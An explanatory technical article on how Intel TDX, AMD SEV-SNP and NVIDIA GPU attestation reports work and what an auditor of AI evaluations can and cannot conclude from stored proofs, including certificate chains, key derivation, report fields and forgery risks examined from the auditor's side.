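# Stored hardware attestations as evidence for AI audits: what CPU and GPU proofs of environment contain and how to check them

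## What a proof of environment says and who relies on it

A proof of environment is signed evidence of who made a processor, which type of chip it is, which security features are on, and which firmware it loaded at startup. (Firmware is the low-level software a chip runs before any operating system starts.) The processor itself produces the core of this evidence through a procedure called remote attestation, and signs it with a key that the machine's owner shouldn't be able to extract. Cloud customers use attestation to decide whether to send secrets to a rented machine. Auditors of AI systems have slightly different needs, because they may not get the evidence until long after the machine has been switched to other work.

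Suppose an AI developer tests a new model for dangerous capabilities. It tells a regulator that the test ran on a server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, and that the chips' protections kept the cloud company's staff from reading or altering the run. A year later, an independent auditor has to judge whether that statement is true. By then the server may have newer firmware, be in another building, or have been scrapped. The developer can provide a log file and a test report, but its own staff could have fabricated both.

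Regulators in other fields already face this problem. Morrison, in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk at an event held by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, recalled from her time as a health regulator that companies send in test reports as PDFs, many with screenshots pasted in. For AI, Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that a company could quietly serve a cheaper model than promised, and that nothing proves customers get the same model that was evaluated for safety. A proof of environment settles only the part of such disputes that concerns the machine. Still, the invented case resembles real designs. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running AI safety benchmarks inside protected hardware and publishing each result, with its attestation, in a public append-only log.

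### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, a common choice in server chips, produces 384 bits, written as 96 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The hash of a firmware image can therefore be used to identify the image. A measurement is a firmware hash that a component computes and records as the firmware loads.

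A machine boots in stages, and each stage measures the next before handing over control. Many designs fold these measurements into one register R. For each new measurement m, the hardware computes

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The final value depends on every item and on their order. A malicious driver that loads at stage five can add further entries, but it can't remove the entry that stage four made about it, since that would mean running the hash backwards.

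A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it offline, even years later, so signatures suit an archive. Ruiloba Portilla contrasts attestation with secure boot, which makes a chip refuse firmware its maker didn't sign. Secure boot needs only a public key on the chip, while attestation needs a private key, and anyone who extracts that key can forge reports. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) uses the term "root of trust" for the hardware secret underlying attestation, such as a value the maker fuses into the silicon.

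An auditor uses certificates to check that a public key belongs to a real Intel chip and not to the developer's laptop. A certificate is a signed statement tying a public key to a name or product. The vendor's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs one for the chip's key, and the chip's key signs the report. An auditor who got the root public key from the vendor, independently of the developer, can check every signature in this chain.

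None of this shows when the report was made. To show that a report is recent, the checker sends a nonce, usually a fresh random number, and the chip includes it in what it signs. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the chip must have signed after the checker generated it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, call the resulting date "rough". The nonce helps date the signature but doesn't show when the chip collected the values it signed, so a chip can sign a measurement today that it took at boot weeks ago.

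The auditor in the example has a worse problem because they arrived a year late and never sent a nonce. A usable proof must then be non-interactive (checkable without sending the prover a challenge) and persistent (stored with everything a later check needs), with public random values and timestamps in place of a nonce.

### The protected environment

A measurement taken at start-up means little if someone can rewrite the machine's memory afterwards. On an ordinary cloud server, anyone who controls the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read and rewrite all of the virtual machines' memory.

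A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes that access. It is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine's software. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, with its own operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the design rule as treating the hypervisor as an enemy. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine, chooses which physical memory it gets, and can pause or kill it. But the hypervisor sees only encrypted memory, and the hardware detects tampering with the contents.

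Asad and colleagues exclude several threats that matter for audits: denial of service, leaks through timing and shared caches, bugs in the customer's own software, and invasive physical attacks on the running machine. Their model trusts the company that hosts the hardware not to attack it physically, but distrusts the same company as operator of the hypervisor. This split is slightly odd even for a cloud customer, and it is worse for an AI audit because the party under audit may own the building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) similarly objects that existing attestation can't show whether a confidential virtual machine sits on a physically trustworthy platform. *Attestable Audits* describes memory encryption as a defence against physical attacks too, but Asad and colleagues cite several recent demonstrations of such attacks on current designs, so an auditor should not rely on that defence.

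AI work happens mostly on GPUs. According to Intel's documentation on GPU attestation, a GPU is not a complete TEE on its own and depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which also supplies the measurements and attestations that establish trust in the GPU. The example server therefore produces nine pieces of evidence, one from the processor and one from each GPU, and the auditor needs all of them.

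### Who does what

Most of this field now uses the vocabulary of RFC 9334, which Birkholz and colleagues wrote. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical specifications, published it in January 2023 as an informational document. It names the roles in attestation but doesn't specify who fills them or set a message format.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Job | In the example |
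|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server's processor and its eight GPUs, which the prover operates |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence under a policy | The auditor |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The auditor, or the regulator who reads the audit |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign | The chip vendors, Intel and NVIDIA |
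| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that acceptable components should have | The firmware publishers: the chip vendors for their own firmware, often the cloud provider for the virtual machine's |

The prover, here the developer or its cloud provider, does not have a role of its own. It owns or rents the attester and presents what the attester produced. The distinction between prover and attester matters because the prover wants a favourable verdict, so the chip's evidence must be reliable even if the prover is dishonest. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require, for many uses, that a device's owner be unable to modify the part that does the measuring or to extract its keys.

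One company can hold several roles. Intel vouches for its processors and also publishes the correct measurements of some of the firmware on them, so an auditor who distrusts Intel can't rely on either. Asad and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent problem for AMD, saying that a deployment replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. If the firmware's source code is public, an auditor can regain a little independence by building it and computing the reference value themselves.

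RFC 9334 describes two models for getting evidence verified. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier it trusts. The passport model is convenient because the relying party needs to trust only one signer, but for an audit a year later the result is a poor substitute for the evidence. It reflects the policy and known vulnerabilities at the time it was issued, and an auditor who holds only the result can't redo the appraisal under a stricter policy. The developer should therefore store the chip's own signed evidence and, optionally, the vendor's result as well.

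Most attestation systems also assume that a failed check has an immediate consequence, such as a bank refusing a connection or a server withholding a decryption key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) calls this essential, because a verifier that only logs attestations where nobody checks them does nothing for security. Stored proofs run that risk. They can't block a bad run, and they help only if an auditor eventually checks them and the developer expects that check.

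### The four claims

When the checks succeed, a proof of environment supports four claims about each chip: its vendor, its type, its enabled features and its firmware.

The certificate chain is the evidence for which vendor made the hardware, but some attestation reports support that conclusion better than others. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that, depending on the technology, the signature on a report comes from either a dedicated hardware module or a software-based vTPM, which is an emulated security chip. A vTPM's signature traces back to whoever runs the emulator, so an auditor needs further evidence before concluding anything about who made the hardware.

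The chip's type appears in the certificates or in a signed field. An auditor can use it to tell a data-centre GPU from a consumer card, and to roughly estimate the maximum computation one machine could have done in the stated time.

A proof needs a separate claim about which features are active because a chip that supports isolation can run with isolation off, or in a debug mode that can open the protected area to outside inspection. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the company's attestation tokens, which include the hardware model, an identifier for the individual device, whether secure boot is on, and the debug status. For the example server, the auditor would want to see secure boot on, debugging off and confidential mode active on all eight GPUs, not just on one chosen by the developer.

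Firmware measurements depend more on outside data than any other claim. The signed report gives them only as strings of characters, and an auditor identifies the firmware by finding the same strings among the reference values that the publisher released for a particular version. RFC 9334 also allows a policy to accept a range or a set of values, so an auditor might accept any version from a given security fix onwards. Some fields in NVIDIA's list describe this comparison rather than the GPU, such as whether the verifier managed to fetch the reference file for the GPU's boot firmware. These fields are a verifier's findings, so a stored token that contains them is closer to the passport than to the original evidence.

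According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the value of this evidence depends on the particular TEE, how up to date the reference values are, and how far the reader trusts the vendor's attestation infrastructure.

### What the proof leaves open

The developer in the example told the regulator about an evaluation, but the four claims are about chips. Linking the claims to the evaluation also requires evidence of which program ran, whether its output was correct, and whether the work obeyed whatever rule applied to it, none of which a proof of environment provides by itself.

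Whether a proof of environment identifies the program that ran is the question most likely to cause confusion, because published descriptions often promise more than the proof shows. *AI Identity* (2026) describes attestation as proof that an AI agent "is running specific, unmodified code", and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes it as proof that a program runs as expected. A CPU's report normally includes a measurement of the firmware and the virtual machine's starting contents. The report does identify the program if the auditor knows which image that measurement belongs to and the image can run only one program. But many images contain a general-purpose operating system with a Python interpreter and a network connection. Such an image can boot with the expected measurement and then download and run any program.

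An auditor can't compute the reference value of a proprietary program. According to *Attestable Audit* (2026, a different work from the similarly named one above), a verifier can then confirm only that something with a given measurement is running, and must take the supplier's word for what it does. Even a backdoored image gets a valid measurement, because a measurement is "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it. The Trusted Computing Group proposes tying the hash to a code review by someone the customer trusts, or publishing the binary where anyone can inspect it.

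Even a known program on a genuine chip can produce a wrong or irrelevant answer. For example, a benchmark script will score the wrong model if somebody loads the wrong weights. *AI Identity* distinguishes attesting the code in an environment from attesting that a specific model produced a specific output. For the latter, it looks to a different technique, which derives an identifying signal from the model's internal states. *Attestable Audits* uses hardware attestation that covers the model, the audit code and data, and the result together. Both approaches have to add the link between model and output, because a report on the state of the firmware doesn't contain it.

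Proofs of environment are even further from showing that a developer followed a rule. Suppose a rule requires the developer to test every model above a certain size before internal use. Perfect evidence from one server shows nothing about models that never ran on that server. Proving that safety software ran doesn't guarantee safety either. *Proof-of-Guardrail* uses attestation to show that a guardrail (a program that screens an AI agent's behaviour) actually ran, but it warns that a malicious developer can still deceive users about how safe the agent is.

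### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "proof of environment" comes from Morrison's talk. She had recently joined EQTY Lab, a start-up that sells records of AI workflows anchored in such hardware, and was explaining what the company adds. "Conventional attestations in TEE enable proof of confidentiality and proof of environment," she said, and EQTY Lab's product complements them with proof of "governance, correctness, and computation". She did not define the phrase further. When EQTY Lab (2024) announced the product, it described certificates and a cryptographic notary but did not use the phrase. Nor is it an IETF term; the nearest term in RFC 9334 is "evidence".

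So the term began as half of a sales pitch, and Morrison had a reason to make ordinary attestation sound incomplete. Her division is still sound. Her categories of computation, correctness and governance correspond fairly well to the program, the output and the rule. Her "proof of confidentiality" is harder to keep separate, because evidence that data stayed secret is mostly evidence that the isolation features were on, and the same signed report contains both.

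"Attestation" has a second meaning in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* covers hardware attestations and, on the same page, attestations that document a model's approved use for annual reviews and regulatory filings. An auditor who asks a company for its attestations may well receive signed forms instead of hardware evidence.

The idea of backing claims about AI with hardware predates Morrison's phrase by several years. In 2020, researchers working on verifiable claims about AI asked industry and universities to develop security features for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. TEEs, often called secure enclaves, then existed on general-purpose hardware but hardly at all on machine-learning chips, and the researchers expected every new accelerator design to need its own expensive security work. NVIDIA has since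 added confidential computing to its data-centre GPUs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits GPU support with making TEEs practical for AI, and lists NEAR AI Cloud, Venice and Tinfoil among companies already offering TEE-based inference in production. These companies sell confidentiality to customers who can send a nonce and check the answer immediately.

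## How a chip's keys show its maker and model

A processor can sign a report because its maker put a secret into it at the factory. The secret is a long random number, usually stored in fuses, which are links in the silicon that nobody can restore once the maker burns them. Only a small security processor on the same chip can read the fuses, not ordinary software, and it starts from code in read-only memory that no update can change. Together these parts form the chip's root of trust, meaning that every later check depends on them and nothing on the chip verifies them.

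The secret is supposed to stay in the chip, so an auditor can't ask to see it. The chip feeds the secret and some other input into a key derivation function, which produces a new number that reveals nothing about the secret. The chip uses this number as a private key and calculates the matching public key from it. Once the vendor has signed a certificate for the public key, anyone can check the chip's signatures.

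The vendor has to learn a chip's public key before certifying it. It can read the key off each chip in the factory, or it can keep a copy of the chip's secret, or of something computed from that secret, and calculate the key as the chip does. The method matters to an auditor because a vendor that can calculate a chip's private key can impersonate the chip.

### Why firmware versions go into the key

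Suppose a chip used one signing key for its whole life and listed its firmware version in each report. Version 6 has a flaw that lets an attacker take over the security processor, and the vendor fixes it in version 7. An attacker could reinstall version 6, take over the processor, and sign a report that lists version 7. The signature would be valid, so an auditor would accept the report.

Chip makers prevent this by deriving a different key for each version. A simplified scheme, with one version number where real chips have several, looks like this:

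s_(n−1) = H(s_n)

k_n = G(s_n)

Here s_n is a secret seed for version n, k_n is the signing key for that version, and H and G are one-way functions. The read-only code starts from the seed for the highest possible version, which comes from the fuses, and applies H repeatedly until it reaches the seed for the version it is about to start. Firmware version 6 therefore receives s_6. It can calculate k_6, s_5 and k_5 from that seed, but it would have to invert H to get k_7. The vendor's certificate for k_7 lists version 7, and an attacker who can only run version 6 has no key that matches it.

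Newer firmware can calculate the keys for older versions. *AMD SEV PKI*, documentation from the confidential-computing software vendor enclaive, attributes this to customers' need to carry secrets from an old version to a new one. A signature under the version 7 key therefore shows that the chip had version 7 or later, which is enough for an auditor who only requires a minimum version. The scheme also needs secure boot, because without it an attacker could write their own firmware and label it version 99.

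### Intel TDX

Attestation for TDX reuses an older Intel technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which isolates single programs called enclaves instead of whole virtual machines. On the example server, two enclaves from Intel do the signing. Intel (2020) specifies the certificates and *Proof of Cloud* describes the enclaves. The chain from Intel's root to the quote (Intel's name for the signed report) has four steps:

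1. Intel's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key. Intel has one intermediate for servers with several processor packages and another for those with a single package.
2. The intermediate key signs a certificate for the provisioning certification key (PCK), which belongs to one processor or server at one set of firmware versions.
3. The quoting enclave generates a key pair of its own, the attestation key, and puts a hash of the public half into a local report. The provisioning certification enclave checks that this local report comes from the same machine and signs it with the PCK.
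4. The confidential virtual machine gets a report on its own state from the processor. The quoting enclave checks that this report also comes from the same machine, and signs it with the attestation key.

The PCK signs a statement about the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the virtual machine's report. The auditor has to check both signatures.

The PCK doesn't come straight from the fuses either. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the processors in a server negotiate a set of shared platform keys. enclaive adds that the PCK derives from these keys, which are encrypted with the processor's own hardware key. The server's operator then sends the encrypted platform keys to an Intel registration service, which issues a PCK certificate if it recognises the processors as genuine. Intel requires this registration even for single-processor servers. The operator has to register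 again after adding or swapping a processor or resetting the keys.

The PCK certificate lists security versions for sixteen components, plus one for the certification enclave and one for the processor as a whole. The list doesn't seem to include the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential virtual machines. Intel asks operators to register again after security fixes to platform firmware, but not after fixes that affect only the TDX module. This suggests that the key doesn't depend on the module's version, in which case an auditor has to read that version from the quote.

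### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's chain is shorter because the key that AMD certifies signs the report itself. The AMD Root Key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key, which signs certificates for the keys of individual chips, called Versioned Chip Endorsement Keys (VCEKs). Asad and colleagues explain that a VCEK depends on both the chip's fused secret and its firmware versions, so a chip gets a new VCEK after an update, and two chips with identical firmware have different ones. A separate security processor on the same die signs reports with the VCEK.

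AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) lists the version numbers in each certificate. Certificates for the server processors codenamed Milan and Genoa contain four, which cover the boot loader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. Those for the newer Turin line contain a fifth. AMD's server creates each certificate on request and doesn't store it. Customers can fetch certificates for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet, so they have them ready on the day of an update.

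AMD almost certainly calculates each chip's public keys from chip secrets that it has kept or can regenerate. The permitted ranges for the four numbers allow about 537 million combinations per chip (128 × 128 × 128 × 256). The service may refuse some of them, but AMD can hardly have read that many public keys off every chip in the factory. Anyone who can calculate an ordinary elliptic-curve public key from chip secrets can also calculate the private key.

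Cloud providers can opt for a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD derives this key from a secret seed it keeps for each enrolled provider, and the provider loads the key onto its machines. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies that a separate intermediate key signs VLEK certificates, under the same root. Asad and colleagues consider the two keys equivalent as evidence of genuine AMD hardware, which is fair if the auditor already trusts AMD. With a VLEK, however, the auditor also relies on the loading process, because the secret behind the key starts at AMD and must be sent to the chip.

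### NVIDIA GPUs

NVIDIA publishes much less about its design. It states that the H100 has a root of trust on the die, measures its firmware at boot and produces a signed report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), written outside NVIDIA, is the best public account of the keys behind that report. Gu and colleagues extracted the certificates and reports from an H100 by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software, and used NVIDIA's patents and public statements to interpret them. Their account is a reconstruction rather than a specification, and it covers one generation of GPU. Red Hat (2026) lists the newer Blackwell generation as supporting confidential computing too, with Rubin to follow. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that Blackwell can start up differently.

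Each GPU leaves the factory with a Device Identity Key in its fuses. A chain of certificates runs from NVIDIA's root certificate through two others, named Model and Provisioner, to the certificate for this key. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of specific firmware, and signs a certificate for that key with the Device Identity Key. It then signs the report with the attestation key.

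The GPU supplies the last two of these five certificates, and the driver supplies the other three. Because the driver runs on the prover's machine, the verifier program that Gu and colleagues examined discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own. An auditor should also use their own copy.

NVIDIA mixes hashes of the measured firmware into the key, where Intel and AMD use version numbers. This is stricter in one respect, because any change to the measured firmware changes the key, even if the version number stays the same. Two reports under the same attestation key should therefore come from the same GPU running the same measured firmware. But auditors can't recompute the key without the fused secret, so they need the measurements in the report to identify the firmware. AMD's server can reissue a VCEK certificate later, but only the GPU can issue its attestation certificate,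 and only while it runs that firmware, so the developer has to save the certificate at the time.

Secure boot protects the start of this process, as it does on CPUs. On some boards, the GPU's own read-only code and a controller made by Microchip both check the GPU's first piece of firmware, so an attacker would have to get past both checks.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
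| Intermediate certificates | Platform CA or Processor CA | AMD SEV Key | Model, Provisioner |
| Last key the vendor certifies | Provisioning certification key | VCEK | Device Identity Key |
| Key that signs the report | Quoting enclave's attestation key | VCEK | Attestation key |
| Firmware input to a key | Security versions | Security versions | Firmware measurements |
| Evidence of the type | FMSPC code | Product name and stepping | Model certificate, going by its name |
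| Evidence of the individual device | Provisioning ID, platform instance ID | Hardware ID | Device identity certificate |

### Identifiers and what they reveal about a fleet

The certificates that show a chip's type are fairly harmless to disclose. AMD's contain a product name with the silicon revision, such as "Milan-B0". Intel's contain a six-byte code, the FMSPC, that identifies the processor's family, model, revision and platform type. An auditor can compare either with the hardware the developer declared.

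The identifiers of individual chips are more sensitive. A VCEK certificate contains a hardware ID, which is 64 bytes long on Milan and Genoa and 8 bytes on Turin. AMD describes Turin's ID as a random number, so it doesn't show the order of production. A PCK certificate contains Intel's Platform Provisioning ID, which *Proof of Cloud* calls unique to the CPU. Intel's definition also covers a "platform instance", a set of processors that share platform keys. Certificates for multi-processor platforms contain a separate identifier for the instance and a flag for whether simultaneous multithreading is on. A GPU's device identity certificate serves as its identifier.

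An auditor can use these identifiers to check that eight different GPUs signed a developer's eight reports, rather than one GPU signing all of them. The auditor can also tell whether two evaluations a year apart used the same server, or whether a developer who declared fifty servers has ever provided reports from more than five.

Anyone else who obtains the proofs can do the same counting. From a public log of complete proofs, a competitor could estimate the minimum size of a developer's fleet, the mix of processor generations and how quickly the operator installs security fixes. An identifier that appeared in two companies' proofs would show that they had used the same machine. On Intel hardware, even a log isn't necessary. *Proof of Cloud* points out that every confidential virtual machine on a server can get the provisioning ID. Two customers can therefore discover that they share a processor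 by comparing IDs.

Vendors also receive information about individual machines. Intel has a registration for each server, and every request to AMD for a VCEK certificate includes the chip's hardware ID and firmware versions. According to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, AMD's interface has no method for listing chips, so outsiders must already know a chip's ID to request its certificate.

AMD designed the VLEK partly for providers that dislike this kind of fingerprinting. Its certificates leave out the chip's ID, and AMD's definition includes an identifier for the cloud provider. An auditor can tell that a VLEK-signed report came from an AMD chip at that provider, but can't use it to count machines or recognise a particular one. For AI audits, it would usually be better to keep using chip-specific keys, show the auditor the full certificates in confidence, and publish only a hash of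 the proof.

### What a valid chain establishes

Suppose that every signature checks out, from the vendor's root key, which the auditor got independently, down to the report. It follows that a key certified by the vendor signed the report. (With Intel and NVIDIA the vendor certified it indirectly, through another key on the machine.) The signatures don't establish anything more than that. To conclude that a genuine chip made the report, the auditor has to assume three things about the vendor and the chip, besides the soundness of the cryptography:

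- The vendor manufactured the chip honestly, with no backdoor that lets someone use its keys or change what it reports.
- The secret stayed secret, both in the chip and in any copy the vendor has.
- The vendor certifies only keys that belong to real chips. Nobody tricked, bribed or ordered it into signing a certificate for a key on somebody's laptop, and nobody stole its signing keys.

An auditor can't test any of these assumptions by examining the proof more closely. A report forged with a stolen key has the same form as a real one. The assumption that the chip's secret stays hidden has already failed once for AMD, when researchers extracted the seed behind the VCEK from Milan chips using software alone.

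According to Intel, whether it keeps a copy of a server's platform keys depends on how the operator registers the server. If the operator registers it directly, Intel stores the keys. If the operator registers it indirectly, by requesting a certificate and supplying the encrypted keys with the request, Intel calculates the PCK's public key and immediately discards the platform keys. The CachedKeys field in the PCK certificate records which policy applies. An auditor can require "false" so that anyone who later breaks into Intel's servers won't find that machine's platform keys there. The auditor still has to trust Intel, because an outsider can't check that the keys were deleted.

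AMD's system seems to require a lasting ability to calculate chip keys, for the reason given above. It is less clear whether NVIDIA's does. *Nvidia Hopper H100*, technical documentation from Edgeless Systems rather than NVIDIA, describes a unique private key "burned into the fuses" at production. If a factory machine generates the key and then burns it in, that machine could also record it.

### An auditor who distrusts the vendor's government

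These assumptions are reasonable for most commercial audits, because Intel has little to gain and a lot to lose from helping a customer fake a safety test. They are less reasonable if the auditor works for a state that regards the United States as a rival and wants to check an American AI developer's claim. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so the US government might be able to compel them to cooperate in secret, and might want to if the model had military value.

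The vendor could easily help the developer forge a report. It could sign a certificate for a key held on an ordinary computer, or calculate a real chip's key and hand it over. The developer could then write a report with the expected firmware measurements and sign it with that key. A year later, the foreign auditor would check the chain and find nothing wrong. This scenario is hypothetical, but the proof can't exclude it, so for this auditor a valid chain means roughly that the vendor is willing to say the chip is real. A valid chain still rules out forgery by the developer alone, provided the secrets are safe.

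Using several vendors doesn't help much here. The example server has both Intel and NVIDIA roots, so a forger needs both companies to cooperate, but one government could order both to do so. *Proof of Cloud* proposes using a separate security chip as the second root, with a certificate from the data-centre operator. This would help if the operator were in a country that the auditor trusts, but the same government can also compel an American cloud company.

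A more promising option is for someone other than the vendor to certify the chip's key. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, describes a "PKI owner" that issues identity certificates for a device's keys. In principle, a laboratory that both states accept could inspect each chip before installation and certify its key under the laboratory's own root. The states could then rely on the laboratory instead of assuming that the vendor certifies only real chips. This would not reveal a backdoor or help if the vendor had kept a copy of the key. The three chains described above all end at the vendor's root, so for now this is a proposal for future hardware or for an extra certificate alongside the vendor's.

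A stored proof commits the developer to particular chips, so the distrustful auditor can also use the chip identifiers to check for forgery. If the two states have agreed on inspections, the auditor can visit the data centre, ask to see the processor with that hardware ID and have it sign a fresh random number. A developer who invented the chip couldn't produce it. The visit wouldn't expose a developer who owned the chip and had used a copy of its key somewhere else. It also requires cooperation, and the main attraction of a stored proof is that the auditor can check it without any.

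## What a CPU's report contains

After checking the signatures, an auditor can read the signed data. On the example server, this is an Intel TDX quote, which software inside the confidential virtual machine can request while the machine runs. An AMD SEV-SNP report contains mostly the same information but differs in a few ways that matter for audits.

*Proof of Cloud* lists the main fields of a TDX quote, and AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines an SEV-SNP report byte by byte. In the field names, TCB means trusted computing base (the hardware and firmware that the isolation depends on), SVN means security version number, and MR marks a measurement.

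| Question | Intel TDX quote | AMD SEV-SNP report |
|---|---|---|
| Which platform is it? | Platform ID, in the provisioning certificate | CHIP_ID; the processor's family, model and stepping |
| Which firmware version does it run? | TEE_TCB_SVN (security versions); MRSEAM (hash of the TDX module) | CURRENT_TCB, REPORTED_TCB, COMMITTED_TCB, LAUNCH_TCB (four sets of security versions) |
| Which features are on? | TDATTRIBUTES (settings of the virtual machine); SEAMATTRIBUTES (settings of the TDX module) | POLICY (what the virtual machine allows or requires); PLATFORM_INFO (what is on in the server) |
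| What did it load? | MRTD (starting contents); RTMR0 to RTMR3 (later components) | MEASUREMENT (starting contents) |
| What did the owner or host add? | MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | HOST_DATA, FAMILY_ID, IMAGE_ID, hash of the owner's key |
| What did the virtual machine add? | Report data, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |

AMD and Intel still change these formats. AMD's specification of January 2025 defines version 3 of the report, while Asad and colleagues describe version 5. TDX quotes exist in at least two versions, 4 and 5, according to docs.rs' *tdx-quote 0.0.5*, the documentation for an open-source library that reads them. Intel's current interface specification for the TDX module is dated May 2026. A developer who archives a proof should therefore keep the matching edition of the specification with it.

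### Who fills in the fields

The chip signs every field in the report but doesn't check all of them. AMD's security processor computes MEASUREMENT and reads the firmware versions itself. HOST_DATA is 32 bytes that the host supplies at launch, and the firmware copies them into each report without interpreting them. The firmware also copies REPORT_DATA without interpreting it, but that value comes from the software inside the virtual machine. If that software supplies the hash of a file containing the words "all tests passed", the chip will sign the hash. The signature then shows that this virtual machine supplied the value, and the auditor has to decide from the other fields whether to trust that machine's software.

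Since October 2024, AMD's specification has also let the host request a report on a virtual machine without the machine's involvement. The host can't choose the report data in these reports, because the firmware fills that field with zeros. The VMPL field normally contains the privilege level of the software that requested the report, from 0 (the highest) to 3, but in these reports the firmware sets it to 0xffffffff.

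Two host settings can undermine a stored report. One makes the firmware write zeros in place of the signature, so the report looks complete but anyone could have forged it. The other replaces CHIP_ID with zeros. The developer can't fix either problem after the virtual machine has shut down, so it should check for both when it saves the report. The Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* describes a request that returns the certificates together with the report. The hypervisor supplies these copies, which is safe as long as the auditor checks them against AMD's root key.

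AMD's report includes REPORT_ID, a random number that the firmware generates for each virtual machine and keeps for the machine's lifetime. If the developer saves one report before an evaluation and one after it, matching REPORT_IDs show an auditor that the same virtual machine existed throughout, without a restart.

### Firmware versions over a whole run

In a TDX quote, MRSEAM identifies the exact build of the TDX module. TEE_TCB_SVN gives security versions, which an auditor can compare with a minimum. Phala's *attestation fields*, documentation from a company that hosts software in TEEs, recommends checking that TEE_TCB_SVN matches the latest version. That check suits a customer who is about to send data, but an auditor should use the version that was the latest at the time of the run, because almost all year-old quotes would fail a comparison with today's version.

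AMD's report needs four version fields because an operator can replace the firmware while virtual machines are running. In AMD's own example, a server starts with firmware 1.51.1 and the hypervisor installs 1.51.21. The new version is provisional at first. The hypervisor can go back to 1.51.1, or it can commit to 1.51.21, after which the firmware refuses to return to the older one. The four fields record different moments in this process:

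- CURRENT_TCB lists the versions running when the chip made the report.
- COMMITTED_TCB lists the versions below which the platform can no longer go.
- LAUNCH_TCB lists the versions that were running when the virtual machine started, or when it arrived from another server.
- REPORTED_TCB lists the versions that went into the signing key. The host can hold this value below CURRENT_TCB for a while, for instance until customers have fetched the new certificates.

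According to Asad and colleagues, verifiers enforce a minimum REPORTED_TCB. That is reasonable for a customer who wants to know whether the machine is safe now, but an auditor wants to know whether it was safe for the whole run. Suppose, as before, that version 7 fixes a serious flaw in version 6. The developer starts an evaluation on version 6, tampers with it, installs version 7 and then requests a report. REPORTED_TCB shows version 7, and only LAUNCH_TCB still shows version 6.

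Even with LAUNCH_TCB, a report can fail to reveal a rollback during the run, as far as AMD's specification shows. An operator could start the virtual machine on a provisional version 7, go back to version 6 during the run, then reinstall version 7 and commit to it. All four fields would then show version 7. A report from the start of the run rules this out if its COMMITTED_TCB already shows version 7, because the platform can't go below that version afterwards. This is another reason to save a report at the start as well as at the end.

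The layout of the version fields depends on the processor generation. On Milan and Genoa processors, the SNP firmware version is in bits 48 to 55 of the 64-bit value. On Turin it is in bits 24 to 31, and bits 48 to 55 are unused. Software that reads a Turin report with the older layout would probably read the SNP firmware version as zero. The auditor can tell which layout applies from the processor's family and model, which version 3 of the report includes.

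### Feature bits and the debug setting

POLICY and PLATFORM_INFO are 64-bit numbers in which single bits have their own meanings. POLICY contains the rules for one virtual machine. The host passes it to the firmware at launch, the firmware stops the launch if the server doesn't comply, and nobody can change it while the virtual machine exists. PLATFORM_INFO shows which features are enabled on the server. For example, a POLICY bit may allow simultaneous multithreading, which runs two threads on one core, while PLATFORM_INFO shows that the server has it off.

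The most important of these bits is bit 19 of POLICY, which allows debugging. Here are two illustrative values:

0x30133 (debugging forbidden)

0xB0133 (debugging allowed)

The policies in the two reports differ in one bit out of 64, and everything else about the reports can be the same. Both have valid signatures from a genuine AMD chip and list the same firmware versions. They also have the same MEASUREMENT, because AMD's formula for it covers the contents of memory but not the policy.

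If debugging is allowed, the host gets two extra commands. One decrypts any 4 KB block of the virtual machine's memory and gives the host the plaintext. The other encrypts data the host has chosen and writes it into that memory. A developer who controls the host could read a regulator's secret test questions, or overwrite the model's answers just before the scoring program reads them. The report doesn't show whether anyone used these commands, so an auditor who finds the debug bit set has no evidence of isolation, even if every other check succeeds.

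TDX has an equivalent debug flag in TDATTRIBUTES, and a quote with the flag set can also have a valid signature. The example server has an Intel processor, so its auditor has to check this flag. SEAMATTRIBUTES needs less attention because Phala describes it as always zero on TDX.

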